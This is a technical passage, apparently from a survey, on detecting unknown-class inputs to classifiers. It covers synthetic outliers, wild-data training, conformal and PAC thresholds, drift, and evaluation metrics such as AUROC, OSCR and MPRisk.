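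Random noise is easier to obtain but much less informative. If the outliers are spread evenly over all possible inputs, even a perfectly trained detector only ranks inputs by their density under the known data. A network trained to distinguish photographs from noise also learns little about how one kind of photograph differs from another. However, if the outliers cover only a small region, training leaves the detector's output undetermined wherever there are neither known examples nor outliers.

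Synthetic outliers are an attempt to cover the region just outside the known data. An earlier method, VOS, fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and samples from its low-density region. NPOS, the method of Tao and colleagues, avoids the Gaussian assumption. It works as follows:

1. Compute the features of the training examples and scale each feature vector to length 1.
2. Select the examples whose k-th nearest neighbour is farthest away. These are probably near the boundary of the known data.
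3. Around each one, draw several random points in feature space and keep the point farthest from the known examples.
4. Train a small network to distinguish these points from known features, while also training the classifier.

Tao and colleagues tested NPOS with 100 ImageNet classes as known and four other image collections as unknown. All methods started from CLIP, a network pre-trained on images and captions, and used thresholds that accepted 95% of known inputs. NPOS accepted 5.8% of unknown inputs on average, compared with 17.9% for nearest-neighbour distance, 19.2% for VOS and 41.9% for confidence after ordinary fine-tuning. Classification accuracy was almost unchanged, at 94.8% compared with 94.6%.

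The synthetic outliers may not account for all of the improvement, because NPOS also replaces the usual classification loss with one that pulls the features of each class towards a common centre. In use, the detector thresholds the resulting confidence without using the small network trained on the outliers. The outliers therefore help only by changing the features.

The outliers also carry no new information about P_out, because the method computes them from known examples. In the idealised version, they follow P_in restricted to its low-density region. If that region holds 5% of known inputs, w is 20 inside it and 0 elsewhere, so the best detector is again a density threshold. It would mistake an unknown class that looks much like a known one for a known class.

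### Weighted points and a guarantee

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning*, also generate artificial points, but they prove that training on them can be enough. Their method minimises the "auxiliary open-set risk". It spreads points evenly over the feature space of a trained classifier, by default three for every training example. It then estimates the ratio of the density of the known examples to the density of the generated points. Points where this ratio is below a threshold τ count as unknown and get an extra weight β. Finally, it trains a network with K + 1 outputs on the known examples and the weighted points.

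The theorem limits how far the trained function's weighted risk R_α can exceed the lowest value in its set of candidate functions. The excess is at most

B·(max(1, β/τ) + β)·εₙ + 4·(1 − α)·B·β·U(τ).

Here B is the largest possible loss, and εₙ shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n if there are at least as many generated points as known examples. U(τ) is the share of generated points where the ratio is positive but no greater than 2τ. Lowering τ reduces the second term, since fewer points of known classes count as unknown, but it increases β/τ, so keeping the first term small takes more data.

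The bound does not depend on where real unknown inputs fall because of an assumption that some candidate function separates known from unknown classes without error over the whole input space. The two groups then cannot overlap. Any input outside the region of the known classes is unknown, so a detector that is correct everywhere outside that region makes no errors on unknown inputs, however they are distributed. The four-cell example violates the assumption because every cell contains both kinds of input. Without the assumption, the bound has an additional term for the difference between the real unknown inputs and the artificial ones, and more data do not reduce that term.

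The proof also assumes that a kernel method estimates the density ratio. That method is too slow for large datasets, so the practical algorithm uses an isolation forest, a standard outlier detector that the theorem does not cover.

Fang and colleagues measured performance by macro-averaged F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and then averages over the K known classes and "unknown". With handwritten digits as the known classes, their method scored 0.953 when the unknowns were pure noise, compared with 0.859 for the best competing method. When the unknowns were letters from other alphabets, it scored 0.825, compared with 0.850 for the best competing method. The method did better with noise, as one would expect from training on evenly spread points, but it also had the best score on four of five tasks where the unknown classes were images similar in kind to the known ones.

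Choosing β is harder. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.16 improved the result for letters, but raising it from 0.01 to 0.64 worsened the results for noise. The best value therefore depends on the unknown inputs, although the method was meant to work without needing them.

### Wild data

A deployed classifier receives real unknown inputs, mixed with known ones and without labels. Such wild data usually resemble future inputs better than a collected set does. A developer can train the separate output d(x) to distinguish labelled known examples from wild data, but exp(−d) then estimates p_mix/p_in rather than w, where p_mix is the density of the wild data.

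Let m be the share of known-class inputs in the wild data. Then

p_mix(x) = m·p_in(x) + (1 − m)·p_out(x).

Dividing by p_in(x) gives p_mix/p_in = m + (1 − m)·w, so

w(x) = (p_mix(x)/p_in(x) − m) / (1 − m).

With m = 0.9, a measured ratio of 2.3 gives w = (2.3 − 0.9)/0.1 = 14, which is the value in cell D.

| Cell | w | p_mix/p_in |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.904 |
| B | 0.51 | 0.951 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.967 |
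| D | 14 | 2.3 |

The known inputs in the mixture push the ratios for A, B and C close together. Dividing by 1 − m undoes this, but it also multiplies any measurement error by ten. With the example's costs, B is worth rejecting when w exceeds 1, which happens when the measured ratio exceeds 1. An estimate for B that is 0.05 too high is therefore enough to change the decision. If the measured ratio falls below 0.9, the formula gives a negative w, which is impossible. The decision about D is much safer because its ratio is far from the others.

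If only detection matters, no correction is necessary, because the measured ratio rises with w and so ranks inputs in the same order. The correction matters when the detector adds w to r(x), because the sum depends on the actual size of w.

### Estimating the known share

Narasimhan and colleagues estimate m from inputs that are certain to be known, that is, inputs where p_out is zero. At these inputs w is 0 and the measured ratio equals m, so they average the ratio over a set of them. They suggest choosing either typical examples of known classes or a random sample of known-class inputs, and they use the random sample in their experiments.

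The random sample is a poor choice if known and unknown inputs overlap. Averaged over P_in, the ratio equals m plus (1 − m) times the share of unknown inputs that fall where known inputs also occur. In the four-cell example that share is 1, so the average is

0.45 × 0.904 + 0.35 × 0.951 + 0.15 × 0.967 + 0.05 × 2.3 = 1.

The estimate would be 1 for any true value of m, and the correction would then divide by zero. Averaging over typical examples from A gives 0.904, which is nearly right.

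Unlabelled data alone cannot determine m exactly. The mixture in the example is also consistent with m = 0.904 and an unknown distribution that never produces inputs in A. Labelling a random sample of the wild data by hand avoids this problem. With m = 0.9, labelling 500 inputs gives m to within about 0.03 at 95% confidence and also provides about 50 examples of unknown classes.

### Training under constraints

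WOODS, a method by Katz-Samuels and colleagues, trains f and g together without estimating m. It aims to have g accept as few wild inputs as possible, provided that g still accepts at least a given share of known inputs and the error rate of f stays below a chosen level.

This works because the accepted share of the wild data is

m·(known-acceptance rate) + (1 − m)·(unknown-acceptance rate).

When the known-acceptance rate is at its minimum, the first part is fixed, so accepting fewer wild inputs means accepting fewer unknown ones, whatever m is. In the four-cell example with m = 0.9 and a minimum known-acceptance rate of 95%, the best detector accepts A, B and C, or 88.5% of the wild data. It also minimises the unknown-acceptance rate, at 30%.

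Training uses smooth losses in place of the counts and starts from a network already trained to classify. The augmented Lagrangian method turns the two limits into penalties. Each penalty has one part proportional to the violation and one proportional to its square. After each pass through the data, the algorithm adjusts the weight of the first part according to how far the network is from the limit. If the violation is still larger than a set tolerance, the algorithm also increases the weight of the squared part.

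Diluted data remains a problem when m is unknown. Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove, for two known classes, that the excess loss on unknown inputs is at most a constant times the sampling error divided by 1 − m. With m = 0.9, this division again multiplies the sampling error by ten. The theorem also assumes a limit on how flexible the network is, which large networks do not satisfy in general. Katz-Samuels and colleagues argue that penalising large weights and starting from a trained classifier make up for this, but part of their argument is a conjecture.

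With CIFAR-100 as the known data, WOODS accepted 48.1 percentage points fewer unknown inputs on average than a strong detector trained only on known classes. It accepted 7.4 points fewer than outlier exposure. Both comparisons use thresholds that accept 95% of known inputs.

WOODS minimises the share of wild data that the detector accepts, so it needs an explicit limit on how many known inputs the detector rejects. A budget for all rejections, as in the formulation of Narasimhan and colleagues, would already fix the accepted share, leaving nothing to minimise. A corrected estimate of w can be used with a budget, with costs or with separate limits.

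### When outliers help

In 2023, Narasimhan and colleagues compared training with and without unknowns, again with CIFAR-100 as the known data. They used half of its training images as labelled examples and the other half to build the wild data. The network was a ResNet-56, and half of the test inputs were unknown.

They measured the loss on accepted inputs at every rejection rate, then took the area under the curve, so lower values are better. Accepting an unknown input counted 0.75 and mislabelling a known one counted 0.25. The next table compares two versions of the combined rule. The known-only version adds to r(x) a score based on the size of the features, and the wild-data version uses the corrected estimate of w.

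| Test unknowns | Known-only, first experiment | Wild data from another source | Known-only, second experiment | Wild data from the same source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.223 | 0.289 | 0.196 | 0.221 |
| Places | 0.286 | 0.305 | 0.210 | 0.199 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 0.226 | 0.243 | 0.226 | 0.209 |
| Scenes, resized | 0.294 | 0.187 | 0.223 | 0.215 |
| Textures | 0.241 | 0.249 | 0.318 | 0.218 |

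In the first experiment, 90% of the wild data were unknown, but the unknowns came from a collection of random images rather than the test datasets. The known-only version was better in four of five cases, although the difference was within the margin of error for places and textures. Counting a repeat with a different image collection, the known-only version was better in seven of ten cases.

In the second experiment, the unknowns in the wild data came from the same dataset as the test unknowns. They made up only 10% of the wild data, yet the wild-data version was better in five of seven cases, including faces, which are not in the table. Having relevant unknowns seems to matter more than having many.

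The resized scenes are an exception in the first experiment. In a related test, Narasimhan and colleagues set thresholds that reject 95% of unknown inputs. For the resized scenes, the detector trained on wild data rejected 0.9% of known inputs at this threshold, while the known-only detector rejected 72%. For house numbers, the figures were 75% and 47%. Training on the same outliers can therefore work almost perfectly for one set of unknowns without helping on another.

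Known-only detectors are not generally safer when the outliers don't match. The plain energy score did worse than the wild-data version in eight of ten cases with mismatched outliers. In a separate test with ImageNet, the known-only rule that did well on CIFAR-100 was worse than plain confidence on all eight sets of unknowns. A version that used a residual instead of the size of the features beat confidence on five of those eight. Choosing between these scores already requires some idea of what the unknowns look like.

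The known-only detectors never use the wild data, so their results should not depend on which collection supplies it. But for the resized scenes, their figure fell from 0.294 to 0.202 when the collection changed, far more than the reported margin of error. Some other part of the set-up probably changed too, so only comparisons within one experiment are reliable.

Later work still uses wild data but trains on it differently. Du's 2025 thesis describes a method called SAL, which first picks out the wild inputs that are likely to be unknown and then trains a detector on them. Its tests include unknown datasets that were absent from the wild data and unknown classes similar to the known ones.

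*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) applies WOODS to photographs of plant diseases and describes the method's assumptions as the most realistic of those tested. Its wild data combine plant photographs with images from ImageNet-O, a collection of photographs from ImageNet categories outside the usual 1,000. A plant-disease app may well receive such images, but it will also receive photographs of leaves with diseases that have no training examples. Training on this mixture does little to teach a detector to reject those photographs unless the wild data include some of them.

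## Setting the threshold

If a score estimates r(x) plus the odds that x is unknown, the threshold λ is the loss assigned to rejecting a known input. Most scores are not on this scale, so the developer has to set λ from data. An energy of −7 or a nearest-neighbour distance of 12, for example, means little until the developer compares it with the normal values for known inputs.

### Limiting the rejection of known inputs

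The usual method needs only some known inputs not used in training. The developer computes their scores and sets λ to the 95th percentile of those scores. The detector g then rejects about 5% of known inputs.

Conformal calibration turns this into an exact guarantee. Given n held-out scores and a minimum acceptance rate a for known classes, λ is the k-th smallest score, where k is a·(n + 1), rounded up. For example, with 99 scores and a 5% limit on rejections of known classes, a is 0.95 and k = 0.95 × 100 = 95, so λ is the 95th smallest score.

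This works if the 99 inputs and a new known input are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which the 100 could have arrived is equally probable. The new input's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The detector rejects the new input only if its score is among the top five, which has a probability of 5%. Ties can only lower the probability of rejection. The argument does not depend on the shape of P_in or the quality of the score.

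Using n + 1 instead of n matters when there are few scores. With 20 scores, the plain 95% rule sets the threshold at the 19th smallest, and a new known input exceeds it with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. The conformal rule uses the 20th smallest, which lowers this probability to 4.8%. With fewer than 19 scores, k is larger than n, and the only way to guarantee 95% acceptance of known inputs is to accept everything.

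The 5% is an average over possible held-out samples as well as over new inputs. Once the developer has drawn 99 scores, λ is fixed, and the true known-rejection rate may be higher or lower than 5%. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) uses an exact formula for this variation. In the example, the true rate exceeds u when fewer than five of the 99 scores fall in the top share u of known scores, and the probability of this is binomial. For u = 9% it is about 0.05, so about one developer in twenty would reject more than 9% of known inputs. With 999 scores, about one in twenty would reject more than 6.2%. A developer with 99 scores who wants 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5% can set λ to the 98th smallest score, which rejects only 2% of known inputs on average.

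*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a simpler bound for safety detectors in large language models. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true rate exceeds the intended one by at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of scores. At 95% confidence, the bound is 13.7 percentage points for 99 scores and 1.4 for 10,000. It is wider than the exact formula, but it holds for all thresholds at once, so the developer can compare several thresholds on the same data.

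The guarantee also averages over the known classes. A detector that rejects 5% of known inputs overall might reject every input from a class that makes up 3% of them. Setting a separate λ for each label f predicts gives a separate guarantee for the known inputs that receive that label, but each λ needs its own held-out scores.

The guarantee does not cover unknown inputs. A score made of random numbers satisfies it and accepts 95% of unknown inputs. In the four-cell example, if B and D exchanged their shares of unknown inputs, the detector that rejects only D would accept 82% of them instead of 30%, but the held-out known scores would be the same. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) notes that known data are enough to choose a tolerable rate of rejecting known inputs, but that trading this rate off against missed unknowns requires examples of unknowns.

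### Limiting the acceptance of unknown inputs

Wild data, which can help to train a detector, can also help to set its threshold. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, start from a clean sample of known inputs and an unlabelled mixture whose unknown share π is known. The share of the mixture with scores above λ is

S_mix = (1 − π)·S_in + π·S_out,

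where S_in and S_out are the shares of known and unknown inputs above λ. The developer can measure S_mix and S_in, and solve for the one that is missing:

S_out = (S_mix − (1 − π)·S_in) / π.

Without identifying any unknown inputs, we can calculate what share of them the detector rejects. Suppose that 20% of the mixture and 5% of the clean sample exceed λ, and that π, the unknown share of the mixture, is 0.2. Known inputs above λ make up 0.8 × 5% = 4% of the mixture, so unknown inputs above λ make up the other 16%. Since unknown inputs are 20% of the mixture, the detector rejects 16/20 = 80% of them.

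The algorithm repeats the calculation at every observed score and picks the largest λ at which the estimated unknown-acceptance rate, 1 − S_out, is no more than a target q, since this rejects the fewest known inputs. Sampling noise can produce impossible estimates. If π = 0.2 and a low threshold accepts 10% of the clean sample but only 7% of the mixture, the estimated unknown-acceptance rate is (0.07 − 0.8 × 0.10)/0.2 = −5%. Liu and colleagues tried smoothing the estimates into a valid distribution, but this didn't improve the results.

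Their guarantee has the form known as "probably approximately correct" (PAC): with probability at least 1 − δ, the unknown-acceptance rate is at most q + ε, provided that each of the two samples has more than

½ · ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) · (1/ε)² · ((2 − π)/π)²

examples. The last factor comes from the subtraction. An error in S_mix grows by a factor of 1/π and an error in S_in by (1 − π)/π, which together make (2 − π)/π. The next table shows what this means for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05.

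| Unknown share π | Sampling error multiplied by | Examples needed in each sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 7,900 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 71,000 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 315,000 |
| 0.01 | 199 | 35 million |

Labelling wild data by hand may be easier than subtraction, and it removes the need to know π. With 738 labelled unknown inputs, the measured unknown-acceptance rate is within five percentage points of the true rate at 95% confidence. If π = 0.1, finding that many unknowns requires labelling about 7,400 wild inputs. Subtraction makes more sense when unlabelled data are plentiful and labelling requires an expert.

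The theorem assumes that the examples are drawn independently, that the known inputs in the mixture follow the same distribution as the clean sample, and that future unknown inputs follow the same distribution as those in the mixture. Liu and colleagues give the example of a survey of freshwater insects, where new samples contain some species that have no training examples. They say the guarantee makes no sense against an adversary, who can choose inputs unlike any in the mixture. The guarantee still holds if the share of unknown inputs changes afterwards, because λ controls a rate among unknown inputs only. It also holds when the score is poor, but λ then has to be so low that the detector rejects most known inputs too.

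Liu and colleagues used an isolation forest and aimed to reject 95% of unknown inputs. On artificial data with 100 to 10,000 examples per sample, the detector often missed the target when the samples were small and unknowns were rare, but generally met it otherwise. It needed far fewer examples in practice than the theorem required. *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the work, includes revised tests on six public datasets. The detector came very close to the target on the two largest, but the share of known inputs it rejected ranged from 0.06% to 85%, depending on the dataset and π.

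### Misjudging the unknown share

Suppose again that π is really 0.2 and that 20% of the mixture and 5% of the clean sample exceed λ.

| Value of π used | Estimated share of unknowns rejected |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 105% |
| 0.17 | 93% |
| 0.20 | 80% (correct) |
| 0.25 | 65% |

Underestimating π is the dangerous mistake, because a developer who assumes 0.17 believes that the detector rejects 93% of unknown inputs when it rejects only 80%. A large enough underestimate is detectable because it produces an estimated rejection rate above 100%. An overestimate makes the detector look worse than it is, so the developer lowers λ. Liu and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds with an upper bound on π, as long as the share of the clean sample above any threshold is no larger than the share of the mixture above it.

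But overestimating π can make the classifier reject many more known inputs. In the revised experiments, overestimates of 0.2 to 1 percentage points raised the share of unknowns rejected by at most 4.7 points and the share of known inputs rejected by up to 24.6 points. This follows from the formula. Suppose π is 0.1 and some λ accepts 95% of known inputs and 5% of unknown ones, which is the target. With π set to 0.11, the estimated unknown-acceptance rate is 13%. To bring the estimate back to 5%, the developer has to move λ well into the range of ordinary known inputs.

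Unlabelled data cannot determine π exactly, just as they cannot determine the known share of wild data, because larger values always fit the mixture too and there is no upper bound. Liu and colleagues compared nine ways to estimate the smallest π that fits, and most approached the true value as the samples grew. They recommend computing three of the estimates and, if these disagree, using the one they call C-ROC. This choice is questionable for safety because C-ROC tended to underestimate π in their tests. Labelling a random sample of the mixture solves the problem here too.

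### What the rates mean in use

A user who receives a label wants to know how likely it is that the input was unknown. This depends on π as well as on the two acceptance rates. Franc and colleagues give the formula for the share of accepted inputs that are known, and the rest are unknown:

unknown share among accepted inputs = π·U / (π·U + (1 − π)·A),

where A is the known-acceptance rate and U the unknown-acceptance rate. The following table uses A = 95% and U = 20%, for 10,000 inputs.

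| π | Accepted | Unknown among accepted | Rejected | Known among rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,425 | 20 (0.2%) | 575 | 495 (86%) |
| 10% | 8,750 | 200 (2.3%) | 1,250 | 450 (36%) |
| 50% | 5,750 | 1,000 (17%) | 4,250 | 250 (6%) |

The same detector can therefore seem excellent or poor depending on how common unknowns are. When they are rare, almost every accepted input is known, even though the detector misses a fifth of the unknowns. However, six out of seven rejected inputs are false alarms, so the person who reviews them may stop paying attention. When half of all inputs are unknown, nearly all rejections are correct, but about one label in six goes to an unknown input.

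### How thresholds go wrong

The most common mistake is to set λ on the training data. Training tends to give these inputs unusually low scores, and with nearest-neighbour distance each one may be counted as its own nearest neighbour. The threshold is then too low, and the detector rejects more new known inputs than intended. Balachandran set a threshold to reject 10% of the training inputs in 96 combinations of networks and datasets, and on average it rejected 19.4% of new known inputs. When he set it on held-out inputs, the figure was 10.0%. He attributes the excess to drift between training and test data, but reusing the training inputs may explain part of it, because he had also fitted the scaling of the features to them.

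Reuse also makes the subtraction method's estimate too high, which is the unsafe direction. If 10% of new known inputs exceed λ but only 5% of the reused ones do, the estimate of 80% in the earlier example should have been 60%. Liu and colleagues avoid this by scoring each clean example using only the isolation forest trees that were not trained on it.

Another mistake is to tune λ on the unknown inputs in the test set. Erlygin and Zaytsev (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems*, report results at fixed unknown-acceptance rates of 10% and 50%, which they call the "false positive identification rate". Fixing this rate is reasonable for comparing methods on a benchmark, where the unknowns are labelled, but the same λ may accept far more unknown inputs from another source. A developer can check for this by setting λ on one collection of unknowns and measuring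 the unknown-acceptance rate on another.

A change in π alters the share of all inputs that the detector rejects, but not the two acceptance rates. In the table, this share rises from 5.75% to 12.5% to 42.5%. It is easy to monitor without labels, but it can also rise because the known classes have drifted, for example after a change of camera. Suppose that π was 10% and the share has risen from 12.5% to 20%. Either π has doubled, or the detector now rejects 13.3% of known inputs instead of 5%. Labelling a hundred rejected inputs would distinguish the two cases, because about 20 of them would be known in the first and about 60 in the second.

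### Thresholds under drift

If the known classes drift, the old held-out scores no longer represent new known inputs and the conformal guarantee lapses. The simplest remedy is to collect and label new known inputs. Balachandran proposes a method for when this is impossible, which sets λ on recent unlabelled inputs. Known inputs above λ are at most all of the inputs above λ, so

known-rejection rate ≤ (share of all inputs rejected) / (1 − π).

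To reject at most 10% of known inputs when π is at most 5%, it is enough to reject at most 9.5% of all recent inputs, less a margin for sampling error. With 4,000 recent inputs and a failure probability of 5%, the formula gives a margin of about 2.2 percentage points, so the detector should reject about 7.3% of them. This holds regardless of how the known inputs have drifted or what the unknown ones look like, provided that the recent inputs are independent draws from the same mixture as the new ones.

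However, as with a rejection budget, rejected unknown inputs count towards the limit. With π = 20%, the detector must accept at least 60% of unknown inputs, so the method is suitable only when they are rare.

Balachandran also tested a version that estimates an upper limit for π from the data. Its guarantee holds only if the drift is large enough compared with the share of unknown inputs that look typical of the known classes, and no one can check this condition without labels. With a limit of 10%, it rejected 4.2% of known inputs on average and never more than 7.5%, in 1,695 test cases with π up to 10%. In the median case, it rejected 67% as many unknown inputs as a threshold set on held-out known inputs did. These results come from a single-author preprint. The drift was the difference between the training and test parts of existing datasets, so the results are weak evidence about changes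 over months of use.

Without labels, a method that limits how many known inputs it rejects under drift cannot guarantee that it will reject every unknown input. Suppose that 10% of known inputs exceeded λ when the developer set it, and that 14.5% of all inputs exceed it now. Perhaps 5% of inputs are unknown and all of them exceed λ (0.95 × 10% + 5% = 14.5%), or perhaps there are no unknown inputs and the known ones have drifted. If the unknown scores are distributed like the top tenth of the original known scores, the unlabelled data are identical in both cases. A method that keeps to the 10% limit under drift can reject only 10/14.5, or 69%, of the inputs above the old λ, so it also rejects only 69% of the unknown inputs when there are some. Balachandran proves that no method without labels can guarantee more.

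Detectors that update themselves can fail less visibly. Some store the inputs that look most unknown and score later inputs by their similarity to this collection. In Balachandran's tests, when unknown inputs were rare and arrived in bursts, over 90% of the stored inputs were actually known. The AUROC fell by 0.163 on average, and by 0.114 in a repeat with new random seeds. At its fixed threshold the detector rejected almost nothing, so a developer could easily think that few unknown inputs were arriving. Comparing each candidate for storage with a fixed set of scores from held-out known inputs prevented the collapse, but detection was no better than without updates.

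## Testing and reporting the pair

Once λ is set, the developer must measure how f and g perform together on new inputs. Most of the usual metrics capture only part of this joint performance, so the same detector can rank first on one metric and last on another.

| Measure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-set accuracy | how often f is right when g accepts everything | g and all unknown inputs |
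| AUROC | how often a random unknown input scores higher than a random known one | f and λ |
| Unknown-acceptance rate at 95% known acceptance | the share of unknown inputs accepted at one threshold | f and all other thresholds |
| OSCR | the accuracy of f at each unknown-acceptance rate | in one version, how many known inputs g rejects |
| Area under the risk–coverage curve | the average loss on accepted inputs, over all rejection rates | which rejection rate the user needs |
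| Selective risk at fixed acceptance rates | the error rate of f when g meets both limits | performance at other limits |

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and a detector with a high AUROC can still accept many unknown inputs. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) compares 21 detectors for classifiers trained on ImageNet. On the NINCO test set, the best AUROC is 0.967, but even the best detector accepts 16.9% of unknown inputs when it accepts 95% of known ones.

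The open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve plots the share of known inputs that f labels correctly against the unknown-acceptance rate as λ varies, and the score is the area under the curve. The common version divides by the number of all known inputs, so the score can never exceed the AUROC. Franc and colleagues (2023) divide by the number of accepted known inputs instead, which gives 1 minus the selective risk.

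The area under the risk–coverage curve reflects both kinds of mistake, but it depends on π and the costs. Narasimhan and colleagues ran tests in which half of the inputs were unknown and the cost of accepting an unknown input was 0.75. With those settings, a system with a perfect f and a g that accepted everything would have a loss of 0.375 per input. If only 1% of the inputs were unknown, the loss would be 0.0075. Two papers can therefore report very different areas for the same system.

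Franc and colleagues propose the last measure in the table, which is the lowest selective risk that a method can reach within limits on both acceptance rates. A method that cannot meet both limits gets no score. The evaluator must choose the two limits, which AUROC does not require, and different choices can change which method ranks best.

### A one-dimensional test

The earlier example from Franc and colleagues, in which inputs are single numbers, shows how these measures can disagree. The three known classes follow normal distributions with variance 1, centred on −1, 1 and 3, and make up 30%, 30% and 40% of known inputs. The unknown class has variance 0.2. Every method uses the Bayes classifier, which changes its label at 0 and at about 1.86, so all have the same closed-set accuracy.

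The paper gives the centre of the unknown class as 3, as did the earlier account of this example, but the published results fit a centre of 2. A detector that uses only the likelihood ratio w would have a selective risk of about 0.24 with a centre of 3 and 0.158 with a centre of 2, and the published value is 0.157. The calculations below therefore use 2, which puts the unknown inputs close to the border between the second and third classes.

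As before, the detector must accept at least 70% of known inputs and at most 20% of unknown ones.

| Score | AUROC | OSCR | Selective risk within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| w alone | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.157 |
| r + 0.2·w | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.143 |
| r alone | 0.76 | 0.86 | cannot meet them |
| r + μ·w, best μ | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.133 |

The last row uses the best μ for each column, so no single detector has all three figures.

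The likelihood ratio has the best AUROC because it rejects inputs around 2, where the unknown ones are. When it accepts 70% of known inputs, it rejects everything from about 1.1 to 2.9 and accepts only 5% of unknown inputs. But it accepts everything around 0, where f confuses the first two classes, and about four-fifths of the remaining errors occur there.

The conditional error r is high at both borders, so a detector that uses r alone rejects inputs around 0 as well as around 1.86. The rejections around 0 prevent many mistakes but catch almost no unknown inputs. When the detector accepts 70% of known inputs, it also accepts about a third of unknown ones. To accept only 20% of unknown inputs, it has to lower its acceptance of known inputs to 58%.

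The two-part score uses the slack in the unknown-acceptance limit. It rejects a narrower band around 2, roughly from 1.4 to 2.6, which leaves room to reject a band around 0 as well. This accepts more unknown inputs, up to the permitted 20%, but f makes fewer mistakes on the known ones.

The high OSCR of r alone is partly an artefact, because the common version of OSCR measures accuracy only on the known inputs that are accepted. At an unknown-acceptance rate of 20%, f is right on 91% of the known inputs accepted by r alone and 83% of those accepted by w alone, so this version ranks r higher. But r alone accepts only 58% of known inputs, while w alone accepts 80%. As a share of all known inputs, f labels 53% correctly with r and 67% with w, which reverses the ranking.

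The same thing can happen with real images, because a poor detector has to reject more known inputs to reach a given unknown-acceptance rate, and the ones it accepts tend to be easy to classify. Franc and colleagues tested six single scores with handwritten digits as the known classes. When the unknowns were letters, AUROC and OSCR ranked the six in exactly opposite orders, apart from ties. With CIFAR-10 photographs as the unknowns, ViM had the lowest AUROC, at 0.860, and the highest OSCR, at 0.995.

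### Whether to reject inputs that f would mislabel

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should reject a known input that f would misclassify. Every rejection of a known input counts as a mistake under AUROC and the unknown-acceptance rate at 95% known acceptance. Franc et al. and Narasimhan et al. consider it correct to reject a known input that f is likely to mislabel. Narasimhan et al. add that ignoring such cases makes detectors look worse than they are.

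In the four-cell example, a detector that rejects cells C and D rejects 20% of known inputs, but only 13% lose a correct label, because f would have mislabelled the other 7%.

The argument for the stricter count is that a rejection may mean more than "no answer". In an insect survey, a biologist may respond to "unknown" by looking for a new species. With π = 0.2, only 14% of the inputs in C are unknown, compared with 78% in D. Although f's labels in C are unreliable, reporting every input there as a possible new species would waste a lot of the biologist's time.

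The answer therefore depends on what happens after a rejection. If a person examines every rejected input and supplies the label, the reason for rejecting it hardly matters. If "unsure" and "unknown" lead to different actions, the system should have both outputs and the test should score them separately. In either case, testers can easily run f on the rejected known inputs too and report how many it would have labelled correctly, so that readers can use whichever count suits them.

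### Scoring single decisions

Estimating how far to trust a particular decision by f and g is a related problem. Erlygin and Zaytsev distinguish it from detecting unknowns, because a rejection can also be wrong. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) proposes a risk score called MPRisk, which people can use to review the decisions with the highest scores.

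MPRisk starts from a mixed prior. Half of the probability is divided equally among the known classes, and the other half covers a continuous range of unknown identities, spread evenly over the feature space. Combining this prior with the features of an input gives u, the probability that the input is unknown, and vₖ, the probability that it belongs to known class k. The score depends on the decision:

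accepted as class k: a₁·u + a₂·(1 − u − vₖ),

rejected: a₃·(1 − u) + a₄·u·N.

A label is wrong if the input is unknown or belongs to another known class, and the first line covers both cases. With u = 0.2, vₖ = 0.7 and both weights equal to 1, it gives 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, the probability that the label is wrong. A rejected input has probability 1 − u of being known.

The last term deals with poor-quality inputs. A blurred photograph of a known person can land far from every known class, so u is close to 1 and the rejection looks safe. N runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the network cannot place the input precisely, so a high N is a sign that the blur may have caused the rejection.

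Erlygin and colleagues tested MPRisk on nine benchmarks of images, speech and text. They kept f and g fixed, removed decisions in order of decreasing score, and measured how quickly the F1 of the remaining decisions improved. The resulting prediction rejection ratio is 1 if the errors are removed first, 0 if the order is random, and negative if it is worse than random. The table compares MPRisk with HolUE, an earlier method by Erlygin and Zaytsev that measures how far the evidence moves the class probabilities from the prior.

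| Benchmark and unknown-acceptance rate | HolUE | MPRisk, equal weights | MPRisk, tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (IJB-C), 5% | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Faces (IJB-C), 20% | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| Whales and dolphins, 10% | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Wikipedia topics (DBPedia), 10% | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Questions (Yahoo Answers), 10% | 0.77 | −0.15 | 0.66 |

With tuned weights, MPRisk was best or tied for best at all 12 settings for images and speech, and at 13 of the 25 for text. Its gains over HolUE were statistically clear on four of the nine benchmarks. Erlygin and colleagues also count a fifth, CLINC150, but 4.6% of the bootstrap resamples there showed no gain, which is too many for a two-sided 95% interval to exclude zero.

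Most of the improvement over equal weights comes from tuning, and the term with N adds little. On IJB-C at 20%, tuned weights give 0.90 without the term and 0.91 with it. Tuning requires labelled examples of the system's errors, including accepted unknowns, and the tuned score can detect one kind of error well and the other badly. On Yahoo Answers, where nearly all errors are rejections of known inputs, the tuned score detects those rejections with an AUROC of 0.90. Its AUROC for accepted unknowns is 0.20, far worse than guessing, so a reviewer who starts with the highest scores will tend to reach them last.

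Another reason not to read u as a probability is that it depends on the prior, the assumed share of unknown inputs. If u is 0.5 with an assumed share of 50%, but the true share is 1%, the same evidence should give about 0.01. Erlygin and colleagues report that earlier work found the method robust to the choice of prior, but that finding concerns the order of the decisions, not the value of u.

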